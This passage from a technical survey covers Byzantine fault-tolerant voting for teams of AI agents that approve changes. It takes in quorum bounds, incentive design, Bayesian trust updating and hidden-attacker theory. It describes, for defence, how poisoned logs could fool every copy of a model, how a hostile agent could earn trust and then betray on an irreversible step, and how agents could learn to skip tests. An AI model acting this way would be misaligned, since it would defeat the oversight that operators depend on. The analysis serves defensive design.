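A deceitful member costs less than a benign one because it leaves evidence. When the others find two contradictory messages with its signature, they expel it and carry on without it. A deceitful member therefore can't block a decision for ever, and the quorum q has to satisfy

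q > (n + d + t) / 2 for safety, and q ≤ n − b − t for liveness.

Putting the largest permitted quorum into the safety condition gives the bound above. An operator can also adjust the protocol by changing the quorum. With ten agents and a quorum of seven, the protocol can tolerate three Byzantine agents, or three deceitful and three benign ones, which is six of the ten. A quorum of nine allows seven deceitful agents but only one benign one, while a quorum of six allows one deceitful agent and four benign ones.

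If members may disagree temporarily, as in some blockchains, n > 2t + d + b is enough. The payments company could not use this weaker rule for an irreversible change, because a server might act before the disagreement ends.

To tolerate one Byzantine agent and two silent ones, UpRight and Basilic both require eight agents, because both rely on the same overlap of quorums. Basilic's larger reductions in the number of agents depend on catching liars through their contradictory messages. If an agent misjudges a change and sends the same signed "apply" to everyone, its messages don't conflict, so the others have no proof against it. Basilic would keep the four payments servers on the same settings, but those settings could still be bad.

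### Agents that look after themselves

The three models above do not account for motive. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduced motive for services whose members belong to different organisations. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic members follow the protocol even against their own interest, while rational members depart from it when they benefit.

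In such a service, every member might be selfish. If selfish members counted as Byzantine, nearly the whole group could be faulty and no bound on f would hold. BAR protocols make following the rules the choice that benefits selfish members most, so the bound on f has to cover only members that are broken or malicious.

Suppose the payments company buys its votes from several vendors, and testing a change costs a vendor $0.50. A vendor could save that money by voting without testing. If the company audits 2% of votes, the fine for an untested vote has to exceed $25 to make testing worthwhile, since 0.02 × $25 = $0.50.

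This logic applies more clearly to the vendors than to their agents. A vendor can respond to a fine by changing its product, but an agent that learned during training to skip slow tests may keep skipping them regardless of the contract's terms. Calling such an agent "rational" would also require knowing what it is trying to maximise.

### Separate limits for wrong approvals and unusable votes

He and Yu designed *Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance* for the case that Basilic misses, in which agents obey the voting protocol and still approve a bad change together. The model keeps f as the number of members that may do anything, and adds two limits for the remaining members:

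- e is the largest number of them that wrongly approve the same bad change.
- u is the largest number of them whose votes on a good change are unusable, because they wrongly reject it, abstain, answer too late or use a form that the vote counter can't match. (In UpRight, u counts all faults.)

The team's operators estimate both limits from tests. For each limit, He and Yu allow a small chance that the true number is higher, written δ for e and ε for u.

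Three conditions on the quorum follow. A bad change can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken ones, so to stop it

q > f + e.

Only Byzantine agents vote both ways, so the usual overlap rule keeps the group from contradicting itself:

2q − n > f.

A good change may lose f votes because Byzantine agents stay silent and u more because they are unusable. To pass, it needs

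q ≤ n − f − u.

The saving comes from the second condition, which does not contain e. A mistaken agent still casts only one vote, so it can't contribute to conflicting group decisions.

With seven agents, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 1, the first two conditions each require a quorum of at least five and the third allows at most five, so a quorum of five works. Even if four agents support a bad change, it falls one vote short. Six agents would be too few, because the quorum would still have to be five and only four usable votes would be certain. If the company instead counted the three mistaken agents as Byzantine, it would have to tolerate four faults and would need 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 agents. He and Yu call this way of counting deliberately pessimistic.

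The comparison of seven agents with thirteen holds e fixed, but e could grow with the team if the six extra agents were copies of the same model. In the extreme case, all the agents that follow the protocol are wrong at once, so e = n − f. The first condition then requires a quorum of more than n agents, which is impossible.

The value of e also depends heavily on δ. In the earlier example of seven copies, each copy was wrong on 10% of changes, and a shared cause made all seven wrong on 2%. Suppose these rates apply to bad changes and one of the seven agents is Byzantine. The other six then give the following limits.

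| Permitted chance that e is too low (δ) | e | Smallest quorum that meets the first two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | 6 | 8, which is impossible with seven agents |

A company that can accept losing its guarantee on 25 bad changes in 1,000 could use a quorum of five, if few good votes are unusable. If it can accept only ten, no quorum size will work, because the shared cause alone accounts for 20. A low e may therefore mean only that the designer has counted the worst shared failures in δ.

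### Calibration, expiry and fallback

He and Yu propose that a company estimate the limits by first defining which kinds of change the team may judge. The company then collects examples with known answers, which may come from executable tests, policy-checking software or expert review. It runs the whole team on these examples and counts the wrong approvals for each bad example and the unusable votes for each good one. To be cautious, it chooses its quorum using the upper ends of the confidence intervals for e and u.

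This takes many examples when δ is small. If a company wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 bad changes would get approval from more than e agents, the 3/N rule means it needs to test about 3,000 bad changes and find none that more than e agents approve.

Some unusable votes result from formatting. He and Yu describe two models that grant the same access to a storage folder but list the fields in a different order. A program that compares the raw text would count these as votes for two different changes, and both might fall short of the quorum. Software can convert both into one standard form, but if two agents interpret a wildcard in a permission differently, the program might add together approvals of different permissions.

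The company records the results in a signed *risk profile*, which names the team, the kinds of change it covers, the quorum and an expiry date, usually 30 days away. The company revokes the profile if a model, tool or document collection changes, or if an audit finds that the team approved something unsafe. Before counting votes on a new change, ordinary software checks that the profile covers that kind of change and that the agents are still the versions tested.

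When a profile lapses, the company can pass decisions to people or fall back on a stricter quorum of n − f. For the team of seven, that means six votes, which would stop a bad change even if four agents wrongly approved it alongside the Byzantine agent, one more erring agent than before. But if the Byzantine agent stays silent and one other agent times out, a good change gets only five votes and fails. The company also still needs to know e, because if the model update that ended the old profile makes five agents err together, the Byzantine agent can supply the sixth vote for a bad change.

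He and Yu report no measurements of e or u. They propose experiments and illustrate the formulas with invented figures. In their example, seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, which no quorum can satisfy, while seven agents from three model families have e = 2 and u = 1, which a quorum of five satisfies. The experiments on mixed teams described earlier mostly found smaller benefits from diversity than this. He and Yu work at OpenKedge.io and promote a related architecture, in which certificates from similar votes determine what AI agents may execute. They also wrongly say that deceitful members in Basilic cannot equivocate, although Basilic defines these members by their conflicting messages. This mistake does not affect the three conditions, which follow from counting votes.

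### When an attacker picks the input

The model's weakest point is that e has to hold for the changes the team actually receives. As He and Yu acknowledge, a limit measured on routine changes can fail if an attacker chooses what to submit. They suggest either proving a limit that covers every permitted input or including in f any agents that an attacker can influence.

The second remedy removes the saving. Counting the three mistaken agents as hostile gives f = 4, e = 0 and u = 1, and the three conditions then require fifteen agents. The plain Byzantine bound requires only thirteen because it makes no allowance for an unusable vote.

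A company can avoid this with a trusted program that passes on only one vote from each agent, so that a hijacked agent can't equivocate. The hijacked agent still counts toward e, and seven agents are still enough as long as no input can fool more than three of them.

That last requirement is hard to guarantee because one phrase may fool every copy of a model. The company could use three model families, with three agents from one and two from each of the others. An attack that works on a single family would then fool at most three agents, which is within e = 3, but one that works on any two families would fool at least four.

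Restricting which changes the team may judge also helps. If a change can only set one of 50 parameters to one of 20 permitted values, there are 1,000 possible changes, and the company can test the team on all of them many times. The protection weakens once agents also read logs or reports, because an attacker can hide instructions in them. He and Yu's proposed tests therefore include poisoned evidence that all the agents share.

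### Learning whom to trust

All the models described so far fix their limits before the team starts work. Agents could instead watch their teammates and adjust their trust during the work. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for teams trained by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward.

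In a *Bayesian game*, players don't know one another's *type*, so they reason about it with probabilities. Here the type is either cooperative or hostile and is set at the start of each episode, or round of play. An adversary replaces the hostile agent's actions with its own. Teammates see only some of what happens in the game.

Li and colleagues say that earlier methods in effect sought an *ex ante* equilibrium, in which agents choose a policy from their initial beliefs about types and never revise those beliefs. Such agents can be too cautious with loyal teammates. In the *ex interim* equilibrium that Li and colleagues propose, each agent updates its beliefs from the history H it has observed. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

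Σ P(θ | H) × min V(π, θ), summed over the possible types θ,

where V is the expected reward and the minimum is over everything a hostile agent might do. The agent is therefore pessimistic about how a hostile teammate would behave, but not about whether a given teammate is hostile.

For example, suppose that a cooperative plan X earns 100 with a loyal teammate and nothing with a hostile one, while a cautious plan Y earns 70 either way. Plan X is better if the chance of hostility is below 30%. Suppose this chance starts at 5%, and a hostile teammate makes an odd move 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a loyal one. By Bayes' rule, each odd move multiplies the odds of hostility by four. The chance rises to 17% after one odd move and to 46% after two in a row, so the agent stays with plan X after the first and switches to plan Y after the second.

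In equilibrium, neither the team nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if policies can include random choices. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst-case adversary.

Exact updating would require each agent to know its teammates' policies, which it doesn't in real use. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using episodes where the true types are known. The adversary learns alongside the team but faster, so the team always trains against an opponent that has nearly finished adapting to it.

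They tested the method on a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a battle from the video game StarCraft II. In the battle, four units fight three enemies, and one of the four turns hostile. With some older methods, the hostile unit lured two teammates away by walking off, which left one unit facing all three enemies. Under the ex ante method, two damaged units mistook the hostile unit's advance for help and fell back, exposing another weak teammate. Units trained with the new method concentrated their fire, and damaged units retreated while a healthy one shielded them.

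Across several kinds of attack, the new method's average reward was higher than the older methods' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the foraging game and 25.45% in StarCraft II. Against the worst-case adversary, it did about as well as a version that was given the agents' true types. Without an adversary, its agents cooperated about as well as agents trained the standard way. This is good evidence that a team can prepare for a traitor without treating every member as one. But Li and colleagues assume that there is a single attacker per episode and that an agent's type never changes during the episode, so their model doesn't cover an agent hijacked halfway through a task.

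*ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model to infer a teammate's type in the cooking game Overcooked. The model reads a summary of the teammate's behaviour and picks one of several known types, and the controlled agent then switches to a policy trained for that type. Here too, the type stays fixed for a whole run. The teammate also shares the agent's reward, so the agent is adapting to different styles of play rather than to an enemy.

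### An agent that behaves well until it matters

Updating trust works only if a hostile agent behaves differently from a loyal one before it does serious damage. If the two behave identically, Bayes' rule leaves the initial 5% probability unchanged, no matter how long the other agents watch.

The result is worse if the defenders are wrong about how a hostile agent behaves. Suppose they assume that a hostile agent misbehaves on 4% of steps and a loyal one never does. After 100 steps without misbehavior, the estimated chance of hostility falls from 5% to about 0.09%. On a decision where betrayal would cost $100,000, the expected loss then appears to be $89 instead of $5,000, so an attacker can gain the team's trust by waiting. This also happened in the experiment with warm-up questions, where attackers first earned high trust scores and then lied.

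Li and colleagues prove a guarantee about what happens as time goes to infinity, so it does not help against an agent that betrays the team once, on an irreversible payment. Such an agent reveals its type only after the money is gone.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that better statistics cannot solve this problem. In its model, a team repeatedly plans a joint action, and compromised members may secretly replace their own parts of it. The team sees its plan and the outcome, but not what each member did. The paper defines *security regret* as the total shortfall, over K rounds, between the best result the team could guarantee against any attack and the result its chosen policy guarantees.

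A small example shows why observation is not enough. The payments company can send each change through procedure A or procedure B. One of them contains a loophole that a compromised agent could use to ruin the change, and the company doesn't know which. The agent never uses the loophole, so every change succeeds and the records look the same whichever procedure is flawed. Whatever rule the company follows, in at least one of the two cases it will send an average of at least half of its K changes through the flawed procedure. Although no change has been ruined, the company's security regret in that case is at least K/2 if a ruined change counts as a loss of 1.

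Sun and Wang's theorem holds even if the team knows which member is compromised, so the team also has to know what that member could do with its access.

They also prove a more encouraging result: if the attacker always does as much harm as it can, the team can learn a secure policy. The constant attacks give the team the information it needs to resist them, which it wouldn't get from an attacker that waits. The average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds would halve it. The proof assumes that the team can solve a difficult planning problem in every round.

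The best defence also depends on what the attacker knows. Choosing plans at random can be essential if compromised members have to act before seeing the team's plan, but it gains the team nothing if they see the plan first. Because the theorem is about learning from outcomes alone, the payments company could also read the rules of both procedures, find the loophole and close it before any agent has used it.
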